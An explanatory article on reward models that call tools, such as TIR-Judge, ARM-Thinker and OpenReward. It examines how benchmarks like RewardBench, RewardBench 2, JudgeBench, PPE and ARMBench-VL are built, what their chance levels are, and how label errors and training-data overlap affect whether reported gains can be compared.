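# Evaluating reward models that use tools: benchmarks and the comparability of reported gains

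## What a reward model with tools does, and how it is tested

A reward model scores or ranks the outputs of an AI system. Developers of large language models rely on reward models because people cannot read and grade every answer a model produces during training. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, name three uses. In the later stages of training, a reward model's verdicts determine which answers the training reinforces. Once the trained model is in use, a reward model can pick the best of several sampled answers (best-of-N). In evaluations, it can stand in for human graders. In each case, its mistakes affect the result. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, describe a common one, which is that reward models tend to favour long, detailed answers and overlook false facts and ignored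 instructions.

Agentic reward models are meant to fix this. They can call tools before giving a verdict, for example to run a short program, search the web, enlarge part of an image or fetch a page from a long document. The verdict then depends on both the model and the evaluation setup, meaning everything around the model in a test: the prompt, the judging format, the tools, the limit on calls and the scoring rule.

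### A number or a written judgement

The older kind of reward model returns a single number. The prompt and the response go in together and, as *RRC* (2026) describes the design, a linear layer turns the network's final internal state into one score. Such a model learns from preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, one of them labelled as better. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, write the quantity that training makes as small as possible like this:

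$$\mathcal{L}_{RM} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the better response, $y_l$ is the worse one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$, the collection of pairs. The score of a response is $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. If the better response scores 2 points higher than the worse one, $\sigma$ gives 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores for the same prompt, so a response that scores 7 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 5 on another.

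A generative reward model instead writes text that ends with its verdict, for instance the letter A or B. Many researchers call it an LLM judge, or simply a judge. Not all generative reward models write an explanation. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates models that write a critique from models that derive a score from the probability of a particular word. Writing matters for tool use because it lets a model produce a program or a search query, which a model that outputs only a number cannot do.

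### The tool loop

An agentic reward model receives the prompt, the candidate responses and a description of the available tools. It writes its reasoning and then a tool call in a fixed format. Software outside the model executes the call and adds the result to the text. The model continues from this longer text and either calls a tool again or gives its verdict.

Xu and colleagues set this down in symbols for TIR-Judge, their reward model with a Python interpreter:

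$$(r_k, c_k) \sim J(x \oplus s_{k-1}), \qquad o_k = I(c_k), \qquad s_k = s_{k-1} \oplus r_k \oplus c_k \oplus o_k$$

$J$ is the judge and $x$ is the user's prompt. In round $k$, the judge writes reasoning $r_k$ and code $c_k$, and the interpreter $I$ runs the code and returns the output $o_k$. The trajectory $s_k$ is the record of everything so far, and $\oplus$ joins text end to end. The sign $\sim$ means that the judge samples its text, so a second run on the same item can differ. After the last round, $T$, the judge produces its verdict $a \sim J(x \oplus s_T)$. The formula shows only $x$ as input, but the judge also reads the candidate responses. Elsewhere in the same paper, $s$ stands for a score.

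Other systems use the same loop with different tools. ARM-Thinker (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) was built for questions about images and documents. It has 19 text checkers (such as word counts and required keywords), a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image, and two that fetch pages from long documents. OpenReward (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) looks up evidence on long answers to encyclopaedic, scientific and medical questions. Its trajectory is a series of tool choices $t_i$ and results $e_i$, followed by the final judgement $y$.

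### One item, two judges

One test item in Xu and colleagues' paper asks for a letter to a friend who has recently moved away. The letter must be in English, use only capitals, and contain at least 40 Os. Response A is entirely in capitals, but Response B has some lower-case text, including the word "remember" in the middle.

Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba that here judges by text alone, counts the O's in each response piece by piece. It finds one O in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, and two in a sentence that has five. Its counts for response A add up to 26, but it gives the total as 23. It counts 20 for response B, which it also marks as being all in capitals. It concludes that both responses fail, then picks B for containing more O's, even though its own total for B is lower.

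TIR-Judge writes a short Python program that counts the O's in each response and compares the response with an upper-case copy of itself. The interpreter returns 58 O's and "True" for A, and 60 O's and "False" for B. TIR-Judge picks A, which agrees with the label. In the notation above, this trajectory has one round, where $r_1$ is the plan to make two checks, $c_1$ is the program, and $o_1$ is the printed result.

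Xu and colleagues chose this favourable example as an illustration, and their judge differs from Qwen3-8B in its training as well as in its tool, so the comparison does not measure how often the interpreter helps. Many judgements also involve nothing to compute. On safety and general-helpfulness prompts, TIR-Judge's training gave the full reward only for verdicts reached without a tool call.

### Formats, accuracy and chance

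Benchmarks for reward models consist largely of items with a prompt, some responses and a label. The label doesn't have to come from a person. For part of their training data, Ding and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write flawed answers and paired them with known correct ones. Hu and colleagues had a language model answer each question twice, with and without the source document, and labelled the answer written with the document as better.

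A reward model can judge such an item in three formats.

| Format | What the model reads | What it returns | When the judgement is correct | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | One response at a time | A score for that response | The better response has the higher score | 50% on a preference pair |
| Pairwise | Two responses together | The better one | The choice matches the label | 50% |
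| Listwise | Three or more responses together | The best one | The choice matches the label | 25% with four responses |

Accuracy is the share of test items on which the model's judgement agrees with the label, so a wrong label counts against a model that judged well. How good a given accuracy is depends on the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from random choice. An accuracy of 55% is slightly above the 50% chance level for choosing between two responses, but more than twice the 25% chance level for choosing among four.

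In pointwise judging, the chance level also depends on how ties are scored. TIR-Judge gives pointwise scores from 1 to 10. Two random whole numbers in that range are equal one time in ten, so random scoring reaches 50% if a tie counts as half correct, as in the tests by Xu and colleagues, and 45% if a tie counts as wrong.

The term "base model" appears in every results table. It means the model that developers started from when they trained a reward model. The base model for the larger TIR-Judge is Qwen3-8B, the model that miscounted above. For ARM-Thinker it is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also accepts images as input.

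### From Themis to judges that learn their tool calls

The idea goes back to 2023, when Li and colleagues built Themis on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. Themis writes a thought, calls a tool, receives the result and writes a rationale. A separate output layer then turns all of this into a number, so Themis is both a written and a scalar reward model. It has seven tools, including a calculator, a translator, a calendar and Google search. For the training data, GPT-4 wrote wrong answers, tool calls and rationales while people operated the tools. Themis learned to imitate these transcripts while also training on the ranking loss given earlier.

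On 1,469 test items, Themis reached an accuracy of 93.3%, against 75.6% for the same Vicuna model trained as an ordinary reward model. Themis did much better than the ordinary model on translation items (90.9% against 33.7%) but worse on Google search items (64.9% against 72.4%). The ordinary model's 33.7% is well below the 50% that guessing would give, so something in the wrong translations probably drew high scores. Li and colleagues built the test items in the same way as the training items, which makes the 93.3% an in-domain result. They also built the test items around the tools that Themis had learned to call.

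The name "agentic reward modeling" comes from Peng and colleagues, who left the reward model as it was and added checks around it:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \cdot r_{RM}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i \cdot a_i(x,y)$$

The first term is the score of an ordinary reward model. Each $a_i$ is the result of one check, $A_x$ is the set of checks that suit the prompt $x$, and $\lambda$ and $w_i$ are weights. Peng and colleagues set all the weights to 1. In their system, RewardAgent, a language model called the router selects the checks. The factual check compares the two responses, looks for evidence only on the claims where they differ, to save searches, and gives each response a score between 0 and 1. The other check extracts the firm requirements from the prompt, such as a maximum length, writes a Python test for each, repairs the test if it crashes, and averages the results.

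RewardAgent required no new training. With GPT-4o mini running the router and the checks, it averaged 72.5% over three benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for the scalar reward model inside it and 45.9% for GPT-4o mini judging alone. By default, the fact check drew its evidence from the language model's own memory. When Peng and colleagues connected it to Google instead, the average dropped to 70.3%, and they suspect that irrelevant search results caused the drop.

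In late 2025 three groups began to use reinforcement learning to train judges to call tools. Hu and colleagues argue that imitation ties a model to fixed transcripts, and Xu and colleagues object that most earlier methods added tools only at the time of judging. Xu's objection applies more to RewardAgent than to Themis, which learned its tool calls in training. In the newer method, developers sample a group of complete judgements for each labelled pair, reward those whose verdict matches the label, and adjust the weights so that judgements with above-average reward become more likely. The reward also depends on the tool calls. In TIR-Judge, a correct verdict earns the full reward only if the code runs without errors, the judge makes no more than three calls and the output has the right format. Otherwise, a correct verdict earns a tenth of the reward. Xu and colleagues report gains of up to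 7.7% over text-only judges in the pairwise format, and Ding and colleagues report an average gain of 16.2% on reward-modelling benchmarks.

By January 2026, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) was describing a general move from judges that read once and decide to judges that plan and verify. Some newer systems split the work among several agents. *AgentV-RL* (2026) uses one agent to follow a solution from its premises to its conclusion and another to work backwards from the conclusion. In *RLAR* (2026), an agent writes the scoring programs. Of 118 such programs, 112 ran as written, but a program that runs can still give the wrong score.

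### Two meanings of "agentic"

The word "tool" is also applied to reward models that don't use tools, such as ToolRM. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained ToolRM to read a conversation between a user and an assistant that can call tools, compare two candidate replies, and choose the one that makes the better call. ToolRM itself only reads and writes text.

Benchmarks of this second type differ mainly in how much of the assistant's work they show the judge. An item in *ToolPRMBench* (2026) contains the history up to one step, a correct next action and an incorrect one. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), the reward model compares whole trajectories on such things as consistency of planning and recovery from errors. A text-only judge can take both tests, so a high score on either is evidence that a model recognises good tool use by others, but not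 that it could run a search or write a working check itself. Judging the letter with 40 O's, by contrast, calls for a tool even though none was used to write it.

Some reward models both judge agents and act as agents themselves. The reward model in *VeriCUA* (2026) judges agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. A final screenshot may not show whether, say, a file reached the right folder, so once the agent has finished, the reward model enters the same environment and looks for the missing evidence before giving a verdict. Training needs a verdict on every attempt, so the checking must be efficient as well as accurate.

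## General reward-model benchmarks and what they measure

Developers mostly test reward models on a few public benchmarks. *RewardBench* by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) was the first to be widely used and contains 2,985 preference pairs on chat, safety, maths and code. Many of its chat pairs match an answer from a strong model, such as GPT-4 Turbo, with one from a weak model, such as Alpaca 7B, so a reward model can do well on them by recognising the stronger model's style.

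Later benchmarks were designed to remove that shortcut. In most *RM-Bench* pairs (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same model wrote both responses, with a small error in one of them. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) take questions with known answers and pair a correct response with an incorrect one from the same model. In Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), this part is known as PPE Correctness. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge four responses to choose from and uses mostly new prompts.

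Two more benchmarks cover questions about images. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) focuses on pairs that small models misjudge. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) has a larger and broader set, labeled by hired experts.

| Benchmark | Source of the prompts | Who or what set the labels | Items | Options per item | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
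| RewardBench | Existing chat, safety, maths and code sets | Strength of the source model, earlier ratings, known bugs and refusal rules, with human checks | 2,985 | 2 | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | About 70% unreleased questions from chatbot users; the rest from a safety set or the builders | Programs, majority votes, language models and rubrics, with manual checks in most subsets | 1,865 | 4 (more in Ties) | 25% (except Ties) |
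| RM-Bench | AlpacaEval, HumanEvalPack, MATH and safety sets | Unit tests, reference answers and human annotators | 1,327 prompts, 9 comparisons each | 2 | 50% |
| JudgeBench | MMLU-Pro, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench | Reference answers and tests, with a second check by GPT-4o-mini | 350 | 2 | 50%, or 25% if both orders must be right |
| PPE Correctness | MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA, MBPP-Plus and IFEval | The checking program of each source | 2,555 prompts, 5 pairs each | 2 | 50% |
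| VL-RewardBench | Seven image datasets | Existing labels or drafts by GPT-4o, checked by graduate students | 1,250 | 2 | 50% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | Existing image datasets | Paid experts for long answers, existing answer keys for most others | 5,211 | 2 | 50% |

MMLU-Pro and GPQA contain exam-style questions, MATH contains mathematics problems, and HumanEvalPack and MBPP-Plus contain programming tasks. AlpacaEval contains open-ended chat prompts, and IFEval contains prompts with instructions that a program can check.

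JudgeBench has two chance levels because Tan and colleagues show the judge each pair of responses once in each order and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that guesses at random is right both times on 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first response scores 0%. A scalar reward model gives a response the same score in either order, so its chance level is 50%.

### How the wrong response differs from the right one

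Liu and colleagues give an example about Schrödinger's cat. The correct response explains that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. One wrong response replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", and another makes the same error and adds a clause. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the correct response 4.48, barely above the first wrong response (4.47) and below the longer one (4.66).

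To measure this effect, Liu and colleagues prepared every response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. They compared each correct version with each incorrect one, for nine comparisons per prompt. "Easy" accuracy covers the three comparisons in which the correct response has the more elaborate style, "normal" accuracy the three in which the styles match, and "hard" accuracy the three in which the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading scalar reward model of 2024, averaged 70.1% across all comparisons but scored 46.6% on the hard ones, which is below chance.

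JudgeBench controls for style differently. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones. They acknowledge that this may make the pairs harder for GPT-4o than for other judges. There is now a second set of 270 pairs, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in addition to the original 350, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists both sets as JudgeBench.

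For PPE Correctness, Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt. They generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, then drew five pairs from each remaining prompt. The wrong answers contain errors that models make without being told to, which are closer to what a reward model has to score in training. Length still partly predicts correctness, though. On the coding part, a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel scored only 31%. If it prefers the longer response, as its name suggests, always preferring the shorter one would score about 69%. Athene-RM-70B, the best model in the overall table, scored 68% on that part.

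The construction of VL-RewardBench affects its scores even more. Li and colleagues had four small vision-language models judge a large pool of pairs, three times each, and kept the pairs that all four got wrong. After human checks, these pairs make up 932 of the 1,250 items. Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four, so it scores only 28.3% on the finished benchmark, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. ARM-Thinker's base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, belongs to the next generation of the same family. If it inherited some of those weaknesses, part of any gain on VL-RewardBench only brings the score back towards chance.

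### One item from prompt to score

Malik and colleagues took questions for RewardBench 2 from WildChat, a project that collects chatbot conversations with users' consent, and made sure that none appeared in twenty widely used evaluations. For one item, they took a question about the root meaning of politics and added the instruction "Please use an emoji at the end of every sentence."

A single language model then wrote all four responses. Different models would have written responses that also differed in general quality, making it unclear whether a poor answer with emojis should beat a good one without them. A short program checked each response for the emojis. One response follows the instruction, and the other three give much the same etymology but don't follow the instruction. Finally, a person checked that following the instruction had not spoiled the answer.

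A scalar reward model scores each of the four responses separately and earns one point if the correct response, the one that obeys the instruction, scores highest. A generative model can either pick the best of the four or rate each from 1 to 10. With ratings, it earns half a point if the correct response ties with one other for the top rating, and a quarter if all four tie.

Each item in Precise Instruction Following, a subset of 160 items, changes that subset's accuracy by 0.63 percentage points. It changes the final score by 0.10 points, because the final score is the unweighted average of the six subset scores. An item in Focus, the largest subset with 495 items, changes the final score by only 0.03 points.

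The Ties subset, with 102 items, works differently. Its prompts have several right answers, for example "Name a color of the rainbow", and the scoring combines two tests:

1. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect answer.
2. The gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

Suppose a reward model gives 8 to red, 7.5 to green and 7 to blue, but 3 to brown and 2 to grey. It passes both tests, because the correct answers lie within 1 point of each other and at least 4 points above the wrong ones. If it instead gives 9 to red, 8 to green and 4 to blue, and the same scores to brown and grey, it still passes the first test but fails the second, because red is 5 points above blue while blue is only 1 point above brown. In training, such a reward model would push a chatbot towards always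 answering "red". With three correct and two incorrect answers, random scores pass the first test one time in ten, so the 25% chance level doesn't apply here.

### Preferred answers and correct answers

A label can record which response somebody liked or which response is correct. The other part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark consists of 16,038 preference votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. If a voter missed a false claim and chose the response that contained it, a judge that catches the claim and picks the other response is scored as wrong. People also disagree about which responses they like, which is why Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy for older preference sets at 60% to 70%.

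Tan and colleagues hold that a response must first follow the instructions and then be factually and logically correct, and that style should decide only between responses that do both. Yasunaga and colleagues used a similar order to label long general answers. Three annotators recorded whether each response was correct and which of the two was better. A pair tests correctness if exactly one response was correct, and preference if both were correct or both incorrect and a majority of annotators preferred the same one. These preference pairs make up 654 of the 5,211 items, or about 13%.

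Safety labels fit neither description well. In one RewardBench 2 item, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct response is a refusal. That label reflects a policy on how a chatbot should behave. Malik and colleagues adapted the policy from an existing set of rules, leaving out categories on which developers disagree, such as how to answer subjective questions. A judge that follows a different policy can lose points without making a factual error.

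### Where a tool could help

The case for agentic reward models depends on items where a check can determine which response is better. These benchmarks contain many such items, but the proportion varies widely among them.

| What the judge has to check | Tool that could help | Where it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and required formats | Code interpreter | Precise Instruction Following in RewardBench 2 (160 items); IFEval prompts in PPE Correctness |
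| Arithmetic and maths | Code interpreter | Math in RewardBench 2 (183 items); maths in RM-Bench (529 prompts) |
| Code | Code interpreter | RewardBench (984 pairs); RM-Bench (228 prompts); JudgeBench (42 pairs) |
| Facts | Search engine | Factuality in RewardBench 2 (475 items); chat in RM-Bench (129 prompts) |
| Small details in an image | Image zoom | Recognition and counting errors in VL-RewardBench (244 pairs) |
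| Tone, relevance, general helpfulness, refusals | Hardly any | Focus and Safety in RewardBench 2 (945 items); preference pairs in Multimodal RewardBench (654) |

The type of label alone doesn't show whether a tool would help. Multimodal RewardBench includes 500 questions about whether a meme is mean. Each has an answer key, but no program can work out the answer. Even where a tool applies, the judge never sees the reference solution or the hidden tests, so a judge of code has to write its own tests, and weak tests miss bugs. The programming language also matters. The code in RewardBench is split evenly among six languages, so TIR-Judge's Python interpreter could run only the 164 Python pairs directly.

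How a benchmark averages its subsets determines how much a tool can change the overall score. In RewardBench 2, a code interpreter can help most on Precise Instruction Following and Math. These subsets contain 18% of the items but count for a third of the score, so a 12-point gain on each would raise the overall score by 4 points. RewardBench instead underweights maths and code, which make up 48% of its items but form only one of its four sections.

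Readers therefore need the subset scores to tell how much the tool contributed to an overall gain. If a judge with a code interpreter improves mainly on Focus, where the wrong responses answer a slightly different question, the improvement probably comes from its training rather than the interpreter.

### Wrong labels

Wrong labels limit the accuracy that even a perfect judge can reach. Suppose that a judge is truly right on a share $a$ of the pairs and that a share $e$ of the labels is wrong. If the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the label errors, then

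$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 95%, and a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. Wrong labels also shrink the differences between judges, so two judges whose true accuracies are 10 points apart will appear 9 points apart.

The assumption fails if the judge and the labels share the same mistakes, which could happen in the Factuality subset of RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort responses into accurate and inaccurate ones. They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick the most accurate response in each group of four, and discarded the roughly 30% of items where the two models disagreed. They also checked a sample by hand, but a false claim that both models treated as true could still have survived. On such an item, a text-only judge that makes the same mistake gains a point, while a judge that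 looks up the claim and finds the truth loses one. Labels made by language models can therefore understate a search tool's contribution.

Programs also mislabel responses. Tan and colleagues found that their automatic checker had rejected correct solutions because of small formatting differences. They asked GPT-4o-mini to judge each solution regardless of format and dropped the responses where it disagreed with the checker. Malik and colleagues ran into rounding differences and mismatched units in maths answers, and eventually checked every item in the maths subset by hand.

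A correct final answer can also follow from bad reasoning. For the maths and exam questions in Multimodal RewardBench, Yasunaga and colleagues paid experts to check the reasoning as well as the answer. About 40% of the samples failed this check because a response reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. That rate comes from 2024 vision-language models answering questions about images, so it can't be carried over to text benchmarks. But it shows that labels based only on the final answer, such as the exam and maths labels in PPE Correctness, can miss flawed reasoning. A judge that marks a response down for such a flaw may therefore disagree with the label for a good reason.

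Selecting hard items raises the share of wrong labels, because models disagree with a wrong label just as they do with the correct label on a hard item. The four small models used to build VL-RewardBench all disagreed with the labels on 3,785 pairs. Li and colleagues checked these by hand and kept only 932. The rest had wrong labels, two incorrect responses, differences of style alone, poor images or questions that needed specialist knowledge. On a sample of 100 pairs, agreement between annotators averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. If both labels are equally common, that corresponds to the same verdict on about 85% of pairs. The final labels should be more reliable than this, because two more annotators reviewed them and the group settled disagreements by discussion.

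### Test items in the training data

A reward model can also score high because it trained on the test prompts. RewardBench is particularly vulnerable to this because it draws largely on public datasets that are also used for training. Hu and colleagues, who built OpenReward, found that the training sets of JudgeLRM and RM-R1, two judges that reason in text, overlap substantially with RewardBench. They were comparing OpenReward with these judges, so independent evidence is useful.

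*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that version 0.2 of the Skywork reward models' training data leaves out 4,957 pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench. That is more pairs than RewardBench contains, because several training pairs can share a prompt. Malik and colleagues suggest, on less direct evidence, that developers may have tuned existing reward models to the first edition of RewardBench. Those models' scores on the first and second editions agreed less closely than did the scores of reward models the team trained itself.

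Developers usually look for overlap using n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or word pieces. Xu and colleagues removed any TIR-Judge training prompt that shared a run of eight or more with the test sets. Such a filter can remove prompts on different subjects and keep near-duplicates. For example, the prompt in the item about politics contains nine runs of eight words. A training prompt on a quite different subject that also ends "Please use an emoji at the end of every sentence" shares three of them, so the filter would remove it. It would keep "Where does the word politics come from? Finish each sentence with an emoji", which shares none, although it is practically the same task.

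Filtering out shared prompts also leaves training problems of the same kind as those in the test. Xu and colleagues made some of TIR-Judge's training pairs from MATH problems and from instructions that a program can check, and PPE Correctness contains both. These parts of the test are therefore close to in-domain for TIR-Judge even with every shared prompt removed. A filter on the judge's own training data also can't show what its base model, Qwen3-8B, was trained on, and several of the source datasets had been public for years before that training.

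New prompts protect better against overlap with training data. RM-Bench uses much the same prompts as RewardBench, so training data that overlaps with one can also overlap with the other. Most of the questions in RewardBench 2 were unreleased before the benchmark came out, but this advantage weakens with time because anyone building a training set can now download them.

### Saturation and successors

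Top scores on RewardBench leave little room for improvement. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 93.1% and 93.6% for two reward models with 8 billion parameters, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes the benchmark as "already close to saturation". The best open model in the original paper by Lambert and colleagues, ArmoRM, scored 89.0%. Part of that difference comes from how the scores are averaged. The original average includes a section of older preference sets at half weight, which many later papers leave out. Without that section, ArmoRM scores 90.8%.

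Existing models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.1%, while a model listed under the same name scored 93.1% on the first edition. The highest score in the June 2025 RewardBench 2 paper was 84.1%, by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. That model scored 98.4% on Focus and 96.7% on Safety, but 84.6% on Factuality, 77.6% on Math and 66.3% on Precise Instruction Following. Most of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in the subsets where a tool could help, which makes RewardBench 2 a better test of agentic reward models than its predecessor.

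The other benchmarks look far from saturated, but the published scores are too old to show how much room 2026 models have to improve. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* still reports about 64% on JudgeBench for GPT-4o and the top reward models. The best results in the original papers were 62.5% on VL-RewardBench, averaged over its three categories, and 72% on Multimodal RewardBench, all from models released in 2024.

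*Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) still tests on RewardBench 2, PPE and JudgeBench, along with RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. However, papers that report results on the same benchmark may use different items from it. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the Ties subset of RewardBench 2 and sets aside 100 items from each of the other five subsets to develop its method. It tests on the remaining 1,263 of the 1,865 items, only 60 of which are in Precise Instruction Following, so its scores are not directly comparable with those on the full benchmark.

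Other work moves away from fixed test sets. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) compares reward models on the cases where they disagree most, and cites earlier doubts about whether accuracy on narrow, static datasets predicts how well a reward model will work in training. The older benchmarks can also be renewed. Frick and colleagues can collect new votes at any time, and Tan and colleagues' method turns any set of questions with checkable answers into new pairs. Each renewal reduces the risk of overlap, but developers must then rerun older reward models before comparing scores.

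## Benchmarks built so that the judge needs tools

On general benchmarks, a tool can help with only some of the items. Two of the groups that trained agentic reward models therefore built tests in which the judge should need to look something up, or look more closely, to tell a good response from a bad one. Ding and colleagues built ARMBench-VL, which has 1,499 items on images, long documents and written instructions. Hu and colleagues built three sets containing a total of 2,000 pairs of long answers to factual questions. Each group used its own test to show how much its reward model had gained, so the meaning of the gain depends on how the group made the items and labels.

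### The three tracks of ARMBench-VL

ARMBench-VL has three parts, or tracks, each with its own source of questions and its own tools.

| Track | Items | Source of the questions | Tools | Judging format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained perception | 550 | V* Bench and VisualProbe | Crop and enlarge part of an image | 163 items with two responses, 92 with four, 295 with an unstated number |
| Long documents | 460 | MMLongBench-Doc | Search for pages; fetch a page by number | 287 items with two responses, 173 with one |
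| Instruction following | 489 | MM-IFEval | 19 text validators | One response, judged true or false |

V* Bench, which is also a tool-use benchmark, and VisualProbe contain questions about small details in large images. MMLongBench-Doc contains questions about long documents. These datasets supply known answers but no responses to compare, so Ding and colleagues had to create them. They first removed questions with very simple answers, such as yes or no. They then gave the rest to Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking, a large open model from Alibaba, which expanded each known answer into a longer correct response and wrote one or three incorrect responses of similar style and length. They told the model to make the mistakes plausible, keep a confident tone throughout and give no hint about which response was right. Finally, they removed items in which a supposedly incorrect response contained the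 correct answer.

They also turned some questions into requests for a description. In one example from the prompt, "What is the hat color of the man on the roof?" becomes "Describe the man on the roof in detail." If the hat is red, the correct description mentions a red hat and the incorrect one might mention a blue hat. To check the color, the judge gives the corner coordinates of a rectangle around the man, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The software crops the image to that rectangle, may double the crop's size if it is very small, and returns it as a new image.

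For a document, the judge starts with one image of all the pages, laid out in rows. It can then search by description, which returns up to five pages side by side, or retrieve a single page by number.

These methods leave two weaknesses. The first is that the mistakes are deliberate, unlike those in PPE Correctness, which models made without being told to. For some items, the prompt specified incorrect responses with much the same analysis as the correct one but a wrong final answer. The analysis may then contradict the answer, which a judge could notice without looking at the image. Testing judges without the image would show how often they can spot the wrong response this way, but Ding and colleagues report no such test.

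The other weakness is that responses labelled correct may contain errors. A description of the man on the roof covers much more than his hat, and the language model could have got his coat or his shoes wrong. The filters that Ding and colleagues describe check whether incorrect responses contain the right answer, so they would miss a false detail in a correct one. A judge that zoomed in, saw the error and preferred the other description would be marked wrong.

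The instruction-following track uses MM-IFEval, a set of requests about images with requirements attached, such as a word limit or a tone. Ding and colleagues collected responses by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is also ARM-Thinker's base model, and kept some that might or might not meet the requirements. The judge sees a response and a requirement and must decide whether the response meets it.

### Scores compared with guessing

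The chance level of the perception track depends on the 295 items with an unstated number of responses. If they have two each, random guessing gives

$$\frac{295\times 0.5+163\times 0.5+92\times 0.25}{550}=\frac{252}{550}\approx 45.8\%$$

If the description items had four responses each, the chance level would be 32.4%, but two each seems more likely because the prompt for those items produces exactly two. Guessing gives 50% on the other two tracks, assuming that the single-response document items also call for a true-or-false verdict.

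| Track | Chance level | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base model) | ARM-Thinker | Gain in points | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 50% | 45.4% | 73.8% | 28.4 | 69.5% |
| Fine-grained perception | about 45.8% | 51.8% | 67.6% | 15.8 | 61.8% |
| Long documents | 50% | 41.1% | 52.4% | 11.3 | 58.7% |
| Average of the tracks | about 48.6% | 46.1% | 64.6% | 18.5 | 63.3% |

The base model's average of 46.1% is no better than guessing, so about 2.5 points of ARM-Thinker's 18.5-point gain over it only bring the score up to chance level.

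On ARMBench-VL, ARM-Thinker gains most on instruction following, which accounts for about half of the average gain, and least on long documents. Ding and colleagues nonetheless write in their introduction that the largest gains appear on long documents and fine-grained perception. ARM-Thinker's 52.4% on long documents corresponds to about 241 correct verdicts out of 460. Random guessing would give 230 on average, and would do at least as well as ARM-Thinker about one time in six. The 11.3-point gain on this track is thus mostly a rise from below chance to roughly chance, which is weak evidence that the page tools work.

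The search tool may be part of the reason. It finds pages with a small version of CLIP, a model that matches images with short texts, and it shrinks the pages before joining them. A page full of small print could be hard to find and to read. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did better than ARM-Thinker on documents, so a higher score is possible.

The 73.8% on instruction following should also be compared with the score of a judge that always gives the more common verdict. Random guessing is right half the time, but if 70% of the responses met their requirements, answering "true" every time would score 70%. Ding and colleagues don't report the split. An uneven split could also explain how the base model scored below 50%. It was judging its own responses, and if most of them had failed but it tended to answer "true", it would be wrong more often than right.

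The amount of training on each track doesn't explain the order of the gains. According to the supplement by Ding and colleagues, ARM-Thinker first learned from about 4,000 examples of image zooming, 1,000 of document search and 1,000 of instruction checking. Reinforcement learning then used about 20,000 zooming examples and 4,000 document examples, but none on instruction following, which the team considered abundant rather than difficult. Instruction following still had the largest gain. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that skill with tools carries over between kinds of task. Alternatively, the tools on this track may account for most of the gain.

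### Whether the validators compute the label

The objection is that such a benchmark is circular. A validator is a short program that tests one property of a text and returns "true" or "false", and the judge's verdict takes the same form. If a similar program produced the label, the judge can get the answer by running the tool.

*MM-IFEngine* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MM-IFEval, the source of the track. The paper has the same first author as ARM-Thinker. The benchmark has 400 problems with an average of 5.1 requirements each. Programs check some of the requirements, and a language model judges the others.

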